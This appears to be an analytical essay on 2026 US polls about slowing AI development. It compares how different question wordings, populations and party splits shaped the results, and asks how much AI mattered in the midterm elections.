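The pace question, which Hendrix reproduces, was about what American AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Twelve percent of respondents wanted the companies to stop development, 43 percent to slow it down, 37 percent to keep the current pace, and 7 percent to speed up. In total, 55 percent wanted development stopped or slowed, and 44 percent wanted it to continue at the current pace or faster.

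The headline fairly summarizes where the public as a whole stood, but most individual Americans did not hold the view it describes. Although 55 percent wanted development slowed or stopped, and 87 percent chose something other than stopping it, only the 43 percent who picked "slow down" were in both groups.

Those 43 percent outnumbered the people who wanted the current pace by six points. To see whether chance could explain the lead, count each respondent as +1 for slowing down, −1 for keeping the pace, and 0 for anything else. The average of these scores is the lead, and its margin of error is

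1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For 43 and 37 percent of 2,051 people, this comes to 3.9 points. The margin CBS published is about 1.16 times what the plain formula for a single share gives, evidently because it allows for weighting. Applying the same factor here gives 4.5 points. Slowing down was therefore probably the more popular answer, though the true lead could be small.

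The question was only about American companies, which partly brought in Trump's objection without mentioning China. Someone who would welcome a worldwide slowdown but not one in the United States alone could sensibly choose the current pace. The question also didn't specify whether the companies or the government should bring about a slowdown. Because "stop" had no time limit, people who wanted a temporary pause had to decide whether that was closer to stopping or to slowing down. The Journal's answer options, as others reported them, separated a temporary stop from a permanent one.

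Amodei's position fits "slow down" quite well. A respondent who agreed with the essay would have had little reason to choose "stop", since Amodei says explicitly that training should continue. But people who wanted a much greater or much smaller slowdown than he did could also choose "slow down".

Sixty-eight percent of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 58 percent of independents and 41 percent of Republicans. The 27-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much larger than the margin of error on that difference, which would be about 7 points even if each party had supplied only 500 respondents. Most Republicans preferred the current pace or a faster one. Yet in a Fox News poll in January, 54 percent of Republicans said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Some people evidently feel that AI is moving too fast but still don't want American companies to slow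 down, although the two polls are eight months apart and Fox News interviewed only registered voters.

On other questions, CBS News found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the network's May poll, most younger and older Americans had already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026). Younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this, which the network thought might be because they knew AI better.

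YouGov weighted the May sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. If it did the same in September, the results may have had the slight tilt towards loyal Trump supporters that Nuttycombe and colleagues describe. If the sample had two points too many Republicans and two points too few Democrats, the 27-point gap between the parties would make the share wanting restraint about half a point too low (0.02 × 27).

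### Whether opinion moved

The 55 percent in the CBS poll doesn't show how the dispute between Amodei and Trump affected public opinion, because CBS took the poll afterward and had no earlier result for the same question. The figure is lower than the shares who had called the pace too fast in the spring, but those polls used a different question, so the gap doesn't mean that Trump had persuaded anyone.

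YouGov's polls for the Economist come closest to a before-and-after test. YouGov asked between May 29 and June 1, and again between October 2 and 5, whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, but the first poll covered adult citizens and the second covered 1,381 registered voters. In the table, the June figures come from YouGov and the October figures from Hendrix.

| Answer or group | May 29–June 1 (%) | October 2–5 (%) |
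| --- | --- | --- |
| Too quickly | 65 | 71 |
| About the right pace | 22 | 21 |
| Too slowly | 1 | 1 |
| Don't know | 12 | 7 |
| Democrats saying "too quickly" | 71 | 82 |
| Independents saying "too quickly" | 59 | 74 |
| Republicans saying "too quickly" | 66 | 59 |

The overall increase is weak evidence of growing alarm. The share answering "don't know" fell by nearly as much, and registered voters probably follow public affairs more closely than other citizens and so are more likely to have an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" rose from 74 to 76 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

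The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 5 points to 23. With about 450 people from each party in each poll, the margin of error on that change would be around 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. So is the difference between the populations polled. If 82 percent of each party's supporters were registered and nobody had changed their mind since June, the two polls would be consistent only if about 98 percent of unregistered Republicans and 21 percent of unregistered Democrats had said "too quickly".

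The parties therefore probably moved apart on the pace of AI between early June and early October. Trump's rejection of a slowdown, and the Democrats' use of it in the campaign, could have caused this, because many voters follow their own party's politicians on issues they haven't thought much about. But the Hugging Face breach, Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation also became public in those four months. YouGov's two polls can't separate the effects of these events, or show whether the parties had begun to diverge before September.

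## The October poll: its question, answers and breakdowns

In the Journal's poll, 28 percent chose "full speed ahead", the only share known from the question. Second-hand accounts give the other three answers as slowing AI, stopping it temporarily and stopping it permanently, but no figure for any of them is confirmed. The question's exact wording, any introduction to it, the order of the answers and the share who were unsure are also unconfirmed. The fieldwork dates, the sample size and the breakdowns by party, age, sex, education and use of AI are unconfirmed too, as is whether the poll included other questions about AI.

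### When the interviews took place

The Journal published the result in October but may have done the interviews earlier. Each of its polls covers many subjects. In January it asked voters about border security, vaccines, the war in Ukraine and other issues, and the poll appeared in a story titled "It's Trump's Economy, and Voters are Unhappy With It", as Mediaite notes. The September poll, which Political Wire reported on the 25th, found that 37 percent of registered voters approved of Trump and 61 percent disapproved. The Journal could have asked the AI question in that poll and saved the answers for a later article, or it could have run a new poll in October.

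If the 28 percent comes from the September poll, respondents answered before Trump signed the accord with AI companies and announced the task force. People interviewed later could have taken either step as a sign that the government had the matter under control or that the danger was real.

### Whether "the rest" wanted AI slowed or stopped

If every respondent had to pick one of the four answers, 72 percent wanted AI slowed or stopped. If some were unsure or refused to answer, the total is lower by their share, but it would fall below half only if more than 22 percent gave no opinion. In this year's other polls on the pace of AI, the highest such share was the 16 percent who told Pew Research Center they were not sure.

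A bigger problem is that the 72 percent may include people who were content with the present pace. In September, 44 percent told CBS News that American companies should keep the current pace or speed up. If the Journal's respondents held the same views, at most 28 of those 44 points could have gone to the full-speed option, so at least 16 percent of respondents must have chosen another answer or given no opinion even though they didn't want a slowdown. That would account for nearly all of the difference between the Journal's 72 percent and the 55 percent in the CBS poll who wanted AI slowed or stopped.

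The two polls may not match that closely, because CBS asked all adults, and only about American companies. But "full speed ahead" is a strong phrase, and someone who thinks AI is already moving fast enough could easily have chosen "slowed" instead. The 28 percent is therefore better evidence of how few people wanted an all-out effort than of how many wanted the current pace to change.

### Slowing and stopping

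The three answers favoring restraint describe quite different policies. Slowing AI down is compatible with Amodei's plan. A temporary stop is closer to the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and someone would have to decide when to end it. A permanent stop would mean giving up whatever benefits further development might bring.

Even without the missing figures, we can infer that the middle respondent chose "slowed" unless at least half of those who gave an opinion chose one of the two kinds of stop. The middle respondent is the person halfway along a ranking of everyone who gave an opinion, from those who wanted AI to move fastest to those who wanted it stopped for good.

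Other polls don't settle whether that many did. In the CBS poll, 12 percent chose "stop", but there was no option for a temporary stop, which is presumably more popular than a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found majority support for an immediate pause, but its respondents could support several approaches at once. Without the separate shares, the Journal's result doesn't show majority support for a pause, let alone a ban.

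### The missing breakdowns

The breakdown by party would be the most useful, because Democrats and Republicans seem to have diverged on AI since June. The party gap in the CBS poll can't replace it, because Republicans who were content with the current pace might have thought full speed was too fast.

If the Journal interviewed 1,500 people, about 600 of them from each party, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points between the parties on the full-speed option, or about 6 with a design effect of 1.5. A gap as large as the one CBS found would be much larger than that. Differences between age groups would need more caution, especially those involving voters under 30, who would probably be a much smaller group.

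## Other polls of October 2026, and why their figures differ

On October 8, 2026, AP-NORC published a poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. In other polls that autumn, the share who thought so, or who wanted AI slowed or stopped, ranged from about 50 to 77 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within three weeks, so most of the difference probably comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they offered.

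### The AP-NORC poll

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between September 24 and 28. It drew them from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the University of Chicago's survey organization recruits at random. Labow gives a margin of error of 2.9 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 2.1 points, so the design effect is about 1.9, and the poll is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

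In July, AP-NORC (2026) weighted its sample by 2024 presidential vote, among other things. If it did so again in September, people who voted for Trump but no longer admit it could have skewed the results. By the same calculation as for the CBS poll, this would change the 64 percent by less than half a point.

AP-NORC asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough, or "at about the right place". "Place" is evidently a slip for "pace", but Hendrix notes that the topline prints it that way. Twenty-seven percent chose this middle answer and 8 percent chose "not fast enough", which news reports shortened to "too slow".

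Respondents also rated several goals for the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Competition with China, the reason Trump gave for rejecting a slowdown, therefore ranked below the worries a slowdown might address. But respondents could call every goal extremely important, so the ratings don't show how many would accept falling behind China in exchange for more safety.

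Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers' jobs and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher who had criticized Trump's approach, also rejected the argument that the United States has to do something because China is doing it.

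In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the pace was "too fast". AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which probably narrows the gap, since leaners tend to hold milder views than committed partisans. Even so, the gap was 22 points, close to the 23 points that YouGov found a week later. Fox News and YouGov polls that asked about the present pace between January and early June found gaps of 5 to 10 points. AP-NORC and YouGov use different methods, so their similar results in the autumn strengthen the case that the parties had moved apart.

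Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Twenty-three percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, 39 percent trusted neither, and most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither was. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31 percent approved, but this disapproval had not led to confidence in the Democrats.

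In January and May 2026, older people were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast, but in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. Young adults may have changed their minds, which would fit Gallup's finding that their views had soured. But the subgroups are small, and the polls may differ as much because of their methods as because opinion changed.

### From 55 to 77 percent

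Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 and found that the share saying AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 percent. He describes them as polls of American adults, although two surveyed only registered voters. The comparison appeared on October 13 and doesn't include the Journal's poll.

| Poll | Fieldwork, 2026 | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Right pace, or keep the current one | Too slow, or speed up | No opinion |
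| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | What companies should do until safety can be evaluated | 77 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| YouGov | October 2–5 | Present pace | 71 | 21 | 1 | 7 |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Present pace in the United States | 64 | 27 | 8 | about 1 |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Present pace in the United States | 59 | 33 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| CBS News | September 16–18 | What companies should do | 55 | 37 | 7 | about 1 |

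Including more polls widens the range of results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. That result may be less unusual than it looks if the poll let people say they were unsure. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found 57 percent saying "too fast", 26 percent "the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", with 15 percent unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the 57 percent to 67. If the September poll had the same share of unsure respondents, excluding them would raise its figure from 50 to 59 percent.

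Chance explains little of the 22-point gap between the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls. Their margins of error are 2.5 and 3.5 points, which gives a margin of 4.3 points on the difference between them. Comparing the highest and lowest of five polls exaggerates the gap somewhat, but not enough to matter here.

Events cannot explain much of the difference between the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls, because both interviewed adults nationwide on almost the same dates. Quinnipiac's total for restraint was 13 points higher than AP-NORC's, and its share for the middle answer was 13 points lower, at 14 percent compared with 27. It seems that about an eighth of the public will call the present pace about right when asked to judge it, but choose a slowdown or a stop when asked Quinnipiac's question.

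### A verdict on the pace and a wish to change it

AP-NORC, YouGov and Fox News asked people to judge the present pace of AI, while CBS News and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do next. A person's answers to these questions can differ, just as a resident can think a town is growing too fast and still oppose a freeze on new houses because rents would rise or the houses would be built in the next town.

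The CBS and AP-NORC polls, taken about a week apart, suggest that many people think AI is moving too fast but don't want American companies to slow down. Sixty-four percent called the pace too fast, while 55 percent wanted the companies to slow down or stop. If both figures are right and opinion held steady over that week, at least 9 percent of adults were in this group. Among Republicans, the figures were 54 and 41 percent, so at least 13 percent of them were in it. This is firmer evidence than a comparison with the Fox News poll from January, although AP-NORC and CBS News define Republicans differently.

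Hendrix observed that most Republicans said AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls with results by party. The exception was the CBS poll, the only one of the four that asked what companies should do.

People who worry about AI may also prefer a different remedy. In Quinnipiac University's September survey, 52 percent said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone worried about people misusing AI might care more about who can use a model than about how soon the next one appears. Other people have misgivings that have little to do with speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and cost them personal connections, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

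Quinnipiac found more support for restraint than AP-NORC did, although this explanation alone would lead us to expect less. The most likely reason is the wording of Quinnipiac's answer choices.

### Safety, China and the United States in the question

The first two answers in Quinnipiac's poll were that companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Thirty percent chose to stop and 47 percent to slow down, for a total of 77 percent. CBS News had offered the same basic choices the week before without that condition, and 12 percent chose "stop" and 43 percent "slow down", for a total of 55 percent. Most of the difference between the totals is in the share who chose to stop.

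The condition gives people a reason to choose restraint. It also makes the stop temporary, at least in principle, so people who would never give up AI for good can accept it. Because Quinnipiac attached the condition only to the two answers favoring restraint, respondents who wanted the current pace had to pass over the answers that mentioned safety. The poll offered no answer expressing the view that evaluation could keep up with development.

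The two polls also asked about different things. CBS News asked about AI research and development in general, which includes the search for new medicines, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems". Question order could also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac's survey covered threats to human survival, trust in AI companies' leaders and the need for guardrails. If those questions came first, as the order of the published summary suggests, respondents already had dangers in mind when they were asked about pace. The two polls can't show how much each difference contributed.

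Still, the 77 percent is useful because it measures how many people accept restraint when the purpose is to check safety, which is close to the purpose of Amodei's plan. In the same survey, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it, so support was high even when the question mentioned a drawback as well as a benefit. Since 19 percent wanted companies to keep their current pace or go faster, at least 5 percent (86 + 19 − 100) held that view and also supported the standards.

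Mentioning China should have the opposite effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Fox News poll that Balara reported gave China as a reason for rapid development, and only 2 in 10 voters chose that answer. But the cautious answer also came with a reason, so the poll can't isolate the effect of either one. AP-NORC's ratings help explain the lopsided result, since about 8 in 10 adults rated human control as highly important and fewer than half gave competing with China that rating. A question that pairs a very popular reason with a less popular one tends to favor the answer with the more popular reason. Republicans care more about competition with China, so mentioning it would probably widen the gap between the parties.

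Naming the United States in the question may also have affected the answers. Fox News and AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in the United States, while YouGov, Pew Research Center and Blue Rose Research asked about AI in general. Among people with an opinion, 60 percent said "too fast" in the Fox News poll and 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 67 to 76 percent in the polls that named no country. The share who wanted AI to move faster was 6 percent in the Fox News poll, 8 percent in the AP-NORC poll and no more than 2 percent in the others.

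This pattern may arise because a question about the United States reminds people of its rivals. But other differences between the polls could also produce it. Fox News asked about the use of AI, which people might judge differently from its development, and "not fast enough" is a milder complaint than "too slowly". With only two polls on one side of the comparison, the first explanation is just a plausible guess.

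### What people say about superintelligence

Quinnipiac's phrase "powerful AI systems" left respondents to imagine how powerful the systems would be. Polls on superintelligence specify how powerful the AI would be, and they ask about building it instead of about how fast AI should move.

The clearest result published in October comes from Bryson Gillette, the firm that had polled for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier. It defined superintelligent AI as a system that outdoes people at almost any mental task, such as science, strategy or persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that of 1,000 registered voters interviewed in late September, 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

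The definition mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because the White House adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI at about the same time.

The 58 percent is lower than the 64 percent in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey who wanted superhuman AI never developed, or developed only once it was confirmed to be safe, but the difference does not by itself show that opposition softened. The 2025 figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions, and some of them might say they support companies building it if asked simply whether they support or oppose it. The 2025 respondents had also just worked through lists of benefits and risks, and they were a sample of all adults.

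A September poll produced a higher figure on a related question. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), an article on a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Some voters may have supported the bill because they liked one part and didn't mind the other, so the 68 percent doesn't measure support for a pause alone or for a ban alone.

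These results provide little evidence about how fast people want ordinary AI to advance. A doctor might want better diagnostic software as soon as possible but not want anyone to build a superintelligence. In the Journal's poll, that doctor could have chosen full speed or a slowdown, depending on which kind of AI came to mind.

### People in the middle

A difference between separate polls always has several possible explanations. A pollster can isolate the effect of wording by splitting one sample at random and giving each half a different version of the question. Any difference between the halves that is too large to be chance then comes from the wording. Ipsos (2026) put some questions in its October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post to half-samples of about 1,270 adults, each with a margin of error of 2.8 points. A difference of more than about 4 points (2.8 × √2) between halves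 of that size would be unlikely to be chance.

Survey researchers have run such experiments on many subjects, and they generally find that far more people choose a middle position when it is listed than volunteer it when it isn't. Some who choose it actually prefer things as they are, while others have never thought about the matter and find the middle answer comfortable. When it isn't offered, both groups have to answer some other way.

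The most useful evidence on AI comes from the AI Policy Institute, the think tank that had asked about slowing AI down in 2023. Its 2026 paper, *The AI Safety Majority*, describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In one question, voters chose between a ban on more powerful AI systems and mandatory safety standards. In another, they chose between a ban and no regulation.

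| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |

The last column is 100 minus the two published shares. Support for a ban was 21 percent when the alternative was safety standards and 63 percent when it was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute calls the first ban "outright" and the second "temporary", so part of the gap may come from a difference between the bans. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42 percent chose a ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Their answers could still be consistent, because a person can prefer safety standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The share who chose neither policy was also larger when the moderate option, safety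 standards, was missing, which suggests that some voters would rather not answer than pick an extreme.

Advocates and opponents of a ban could both quote the survey accurately, with advocates citing the 63 percent and opponents the 21 percent. Similarly, how people content with the present pace answered the Journal's question would have depended on how the neighboring answers sounded.

The two Fox News polls give a rough idea of this. In January, when voters could say the pace was about right, 33 percent did so and 6 percent said "too slowly". In December, voters were asked to choose between careful and rapid development, and about 20 percent chose rapid. Suppose that opinion was the same in both months, that the 6 percent would all have chosen rapid development, and that everyone who thought AI was moving too quickly would have chosen careful development. Then the 33 percent who said "about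 right" would have split into roughly 14 points for rapid development and 19 for careful development.

More than half of the contented voters would thus have picked the cautious answer. That seems natural, because a person can think the present pace is already careful. The Journal's closest alternative to full speed was less appealing to such a person, because wanting AI "slowed" implies wanting a change. A larger share of contented people may therefore have chosen full speed in the Journal's poll than chose rapid development in the Fox News poll.

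Poll figures also depend on how easy the pollster makes it to give no opinion. In the October poll by Ipsos, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), leaving about 1 percent who gave neither answer. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 53 percent said harm, 34 percent said good and 13 percent gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the negative shares were close, at 58 percent in the Ipsos poll and 61 percent in Quinnipiac's, even though the positive shares of all respondents differed by 8 points. Even the small difference in the negative shares may exist because one question was about society and the other about daily life.

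### Why 35 percent and 28 percent can both be right

In the AP-NORC poll, 35 percent of adults (27 + 8) did not call the pace too fast. In the Journal's poll, 28 percent wanted full speed. The two polls measured different things, so the seven-point gap does not by itself show that opposition to a slowdown shrank.

A statistical test wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the Journal interviewed 1,500 people and its design effect was 1.5, both figures have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 4. The gap is therefore probably too large to be chance. But the test only shows that the two questions would get different results if pollsters asked everyone, whether because opinion changed or because the questions differ.

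To see what the change of question could do, suppose that opinion was exactly the same in both polls. Let s, m and f be the fractions of people answering "not fast enough", "about right" and "too fast" who would choose full speed from the Journal's list. The full-speed share, in percent, is then

8s + 27m + 64f

The table shows the result for some possible values.

| "Not fast enough" choosing full speed | "About right" choosing full speed | "Too fast" choosing full speed | Full-speed share |
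| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | None | 35 |
| All | Three quarters | None | 28 |
| All | Half | One in ten | 28 |
| All | Half | None | 21.5 |
| All | None | None | 8 |

Two different sets of assumptions give the Journal's 28 percent without anyone changing their mind. In one, a quarter of the people content with the pace choose "slowed". In the other, half of them do, and one in ten of those who find the pace too fast still choose full speed, perhaps because they fear China more than they dislike the pace. That combination of views is plausible, since the CBS and AP-NORC results suggest that at least one in seven of the people who called the pace too fast didn't want American companies to slow down.

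Even the direction of any change in enthusiasm is uncertain. If everyone content with the pace would have chosen full speed, and nobody who found it too fast, unchanged opinion would have given 35 percent, and the Journal's 28 percent would suggest a fall. If only half of the contented would have chosen it, unchanged opinion would have given 21.5 percent, and the Journal's figure would suggest a rise. A pollster would have to put both questions to the same people to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

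The Journal may also have interviewed its respondents before AP-NORC did, in which case the 28 percent figure would be the earlier one and the two polls could not show a fall from 35 percent. The difference between adults and registered voters matters less, since it would probably shift the result by a point or two at most.

Measuring change requires asking the same question at two different times. Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life in both March and late September, and the share expecting more harm than good went from 55 percent to 53 percent. That opinion hardly changed despite the Hugging Face breach and the dispute over a slowdown.

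## How the result was reported and used, October to December 2026

The Journal published the 28 percent figure in the last weeks of the midterm campaign, while AI companies and their critics were arguing about what voters thought of AI. No politician, company or campaign group is confirmed to have used the figure. The companies and critics were mostly arguing about whether AI would change anyone's vote, which a poll question about pace doesn't measure.

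### The short version of the result

The wording of the Journal's headline and opening paragraphs is unconfirmed. The short summary that others repeated distinguishes slowing AI from stopping it, which many summaries of AI polls don't. But it omits the question's wording and the separate shares for the three kinds of restraint, and its phrase "the rest" doesn't account for people without an opinion.

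The short version, which gives only the 28 percent for full speed, could also support opposite headlines. Three answers shared the other 72 percent, so full speed could have been the most popular answer, for instance if the others drew 27, 25 and 20 percent. An AI company could then have correctly said that more voters chose full speed than any other answer, and a campaigner for a pause could have correctly said that most voters rejected it. Such a split is unlikely, given that 43 percent chose "slow down" in the CBS News poll, but ruling it out would require the shares for the other three answers.

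Like Hendrix's comparison of five polls, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) does not use the figure. The article, published on October 30 in the AI newsletter Transformer, reviews the evidence on AI and the midterms and relies on polls that asked voters which issues mattered most to them.

### How few voters put AI first

Groups backed by the AI industry argued that people don't dislike AI enough to change how they vote. This is also the main objection to treating the Journal's result as a mandate for a slowdown. Voters can tell a pollster they want AI slowed and still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

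The October polls support the first half of this objection, that few voters put AI first. In a national New York Times/Siena poll published on October 23, voters named, in their own words, the issue most important to their vote. Less than half a percent named AI or data centers, an answer that tied for 19th place, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released three days later, 3 percent picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

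In Ipsos's October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, at least half of Americans called every listed category of household purchase unaffordable, according to ABC News' *Democrats lead Republicans in House vote choice* (2026).

A question that allows only one answer understates how many voters care about an issue, though, because it misses their second and third concerns. In mid-October, AP-NORC let registered voters name several top issues. *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (Peoples and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 named the economy or the cost of living, and about two thirds each named healthcare and the war in Iran. Those shares add up to more than 200 percent, so voters named more than two issues on average. The share naming the economy was almost four times as large as in the Times/Siena poll. AI's share would presumably have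 been larger too, but the Times/Siena result doesn't show by how much.

Hashim and colleagues find it remarkable that AI, which affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election, ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in a Times/Siena poll of battleground states and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The battleground ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because fewer than 1 percent of voters there named AI. For a result of 1 percent among 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so chance could easily reorder the issues at the bottom of the list. Such a ranking is also a poor guide to what can matter in an election, since crime came below AI and few campaign managers would ignore crime for that reason.

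Far more voters were concerned about AI than based their vote on it. In December 2025, 63 percent of voters had told Fox News they were extremely or very concerned about AI, but the question allowed them to be equally concerned about everything else on the list.

### What the campaigns spent money on

Campaign advertising is a second kind of evidence about what influences votes, because candidates have to choose what to talk about. A Washington Post analysis of October 8, which Hashim and colleagues cite, ranked technology and AI sixth by spending among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime and public safety.

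The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which runs the party's House campaigns, also mentioned AI and data centers in its "redbox" messages for almost half of the key battleground races. A redbox is a public web page where a campaign posts the messages it would like outside groups to use, because election law restricts private coordination with them. The figure comes from an analysis by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants to show that AI matters to voters. That aim may have influenced what the group counted as a mention, but the messages are public, so readers can check.

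Most of this advertising did not address the pace of AI. The redbox messages focused on Republicans who had supported a bill giving data center developers $80 billion in tax breaks. A voter can oppose that bill and still want AI to move at full speed, as long as the companies pay for their own buildings. Opposition to data centers could slow AI by making it harder to build computing capacity, but people also oppose them because of electricity bills or nearby land use.

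Republicans also used the issue. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers, and in Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Both parties evidently saw ties to the industry as a weakness in an opponent, which fits the AP-NORC finding that neither party had much of an advantage on AI.

An advertisement in Montana came closer to the subject of the Journal's question. It featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Someone in the campaign thought the warning would win votes, or at least attract attention and donations, but one advertisement is little evidence that it did.

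Spending is an imperfect guide to voters' views because it reflects what campaigns believe about them, and campaigns can be wrong. Groups on both sides of the AI debate also had money to spend on the subject whether or not voters were interested in it.

### Small groups and close races

Brad Carson leads Public First, a network of political action committees that campaigns for AI safety. He answers the objection that voters rank AI low among issues by arguing that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues give gun safety and abortion as precedents. Neither has been a top-five issue for most voters, yet enough people have voted solely on one of them to swing elections.

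The arithmetic shows how close a race has to be for this to work. Let k be the percentage of voters who decide on AI alone, and let a be the fraction of them who would have supported the candidate they prefer on AI anyway. Only the others switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between the two changes by

2k(1 − a)

percentage points. The table gives the change for three values of k, on the assumption that all these voters want the same thing.

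| Voters deciding on AI alone (k, %) | Change in margin if half already agreed with the candidate | Change if three quarters already did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 1 | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 3 points | 1.5 points |

If the Times/Siena figure of less than half a percent is right, AI could decide only an extremely close race. At the 3 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, it could decide quite a few, but that question was about the country's most important problem, and many people vote on something else. The last column may be more realistic, because Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI, and those who care most may already be voting Democratic.

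The comparison with guns and abortion is also imperfect because voters on those issues can usually tell which candidate agrees with them, often from ratings by long-established organizations. In 2026, a voter who wanted AI slowed might have had to choose between two candidates who both criticized data centers but said nothing about how fast companies should develop new models.

### What the midterm election could show

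The November 3 election was a poor test of opinion on AI, because so many people were voting based on their view of the president. In Marist Poll's *U.S. Midterm Elections, October 2026* (2026), 44 percent of likely voters said their vote for Congress was mainly against Trump and 21 percent said it was mainly for him. The other 35 percent said he wasn't influencing their vote very much. Democrats led by 52 to 44 percent.

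Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have contributed to the vote against him, but a separate effect is hard to find. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In the Journal's poll that month, 61 percent of registered voters disapproved of his overall performance. Most of the disapproval on AI could therefore come from people who disapproved of nearly everything he did.

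The Democrats' national lead is also hard to attribute to AI. On October 21, *Poll*, an NPR report (Fowler, 2026), described record support for Democratic congressional candidates among voters who thought the party better at handling their top issues. But AP-NORC had found the two parties almost level on AI.

Majority support for slowing AI would not necessarily put a party that favors it ahead in voting intention. In the Journal's January poll, respondents preferred Republicans on the economy and inflation by 6 points, on immigration by 11 and on border security by 28, according to Mediaite. Yet 47 percent favored the Democrats for Congress and 43 percent the Republicans.

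Hashim and colleagues concluded a few days before the election that no candidate could credibly say AI had won or lost them the race. They thought AI played a small but meaningful part by feeding broader worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. This is plausible and would explain why campaigns talked about AI even though few voters ranked it first. But if voters care about AI mainly because of electricity bills, cheaper electricity might satisfy them without any change in the pace of AI development.

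A better test would compare candidates who campaigned on AI with others from the same party in similar districts. This could still mislead, because campaigns presumably raised AI where they expected the issue to be popular. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has made this comparison for the November results, or whether exit polls included questions about AI.

### The case for a lasting majority

People who think the majority for restraint will last can accept most of this. A majority can matter to politicians without deciding an election, since they also try not to give opponents an easy line of attack. Hashim and colleagues expect the issue to grow as AI becomes more capable and its economic effects appear. They note that the share of voters who rank AI as their top issue is tiny but much higher than most people would have predicted when ChatGPT appeared four years earlier.

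Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had made a related argument about a survey from February and March. He told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that concern about AI was bipartisan and that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do, so either party could gain by persuading people that it had the right approach.

Later polls have partly undercut this. By the autumn, the gap between the parties on the pace of AI had widened to more than 20 points in the AP-NORC and YouGov polls. Such a large change within a few months suggests that many people held their views loosely enough to follow their party. The wider gap also makes it harder for either party to use the issue to win over the other's supporters.

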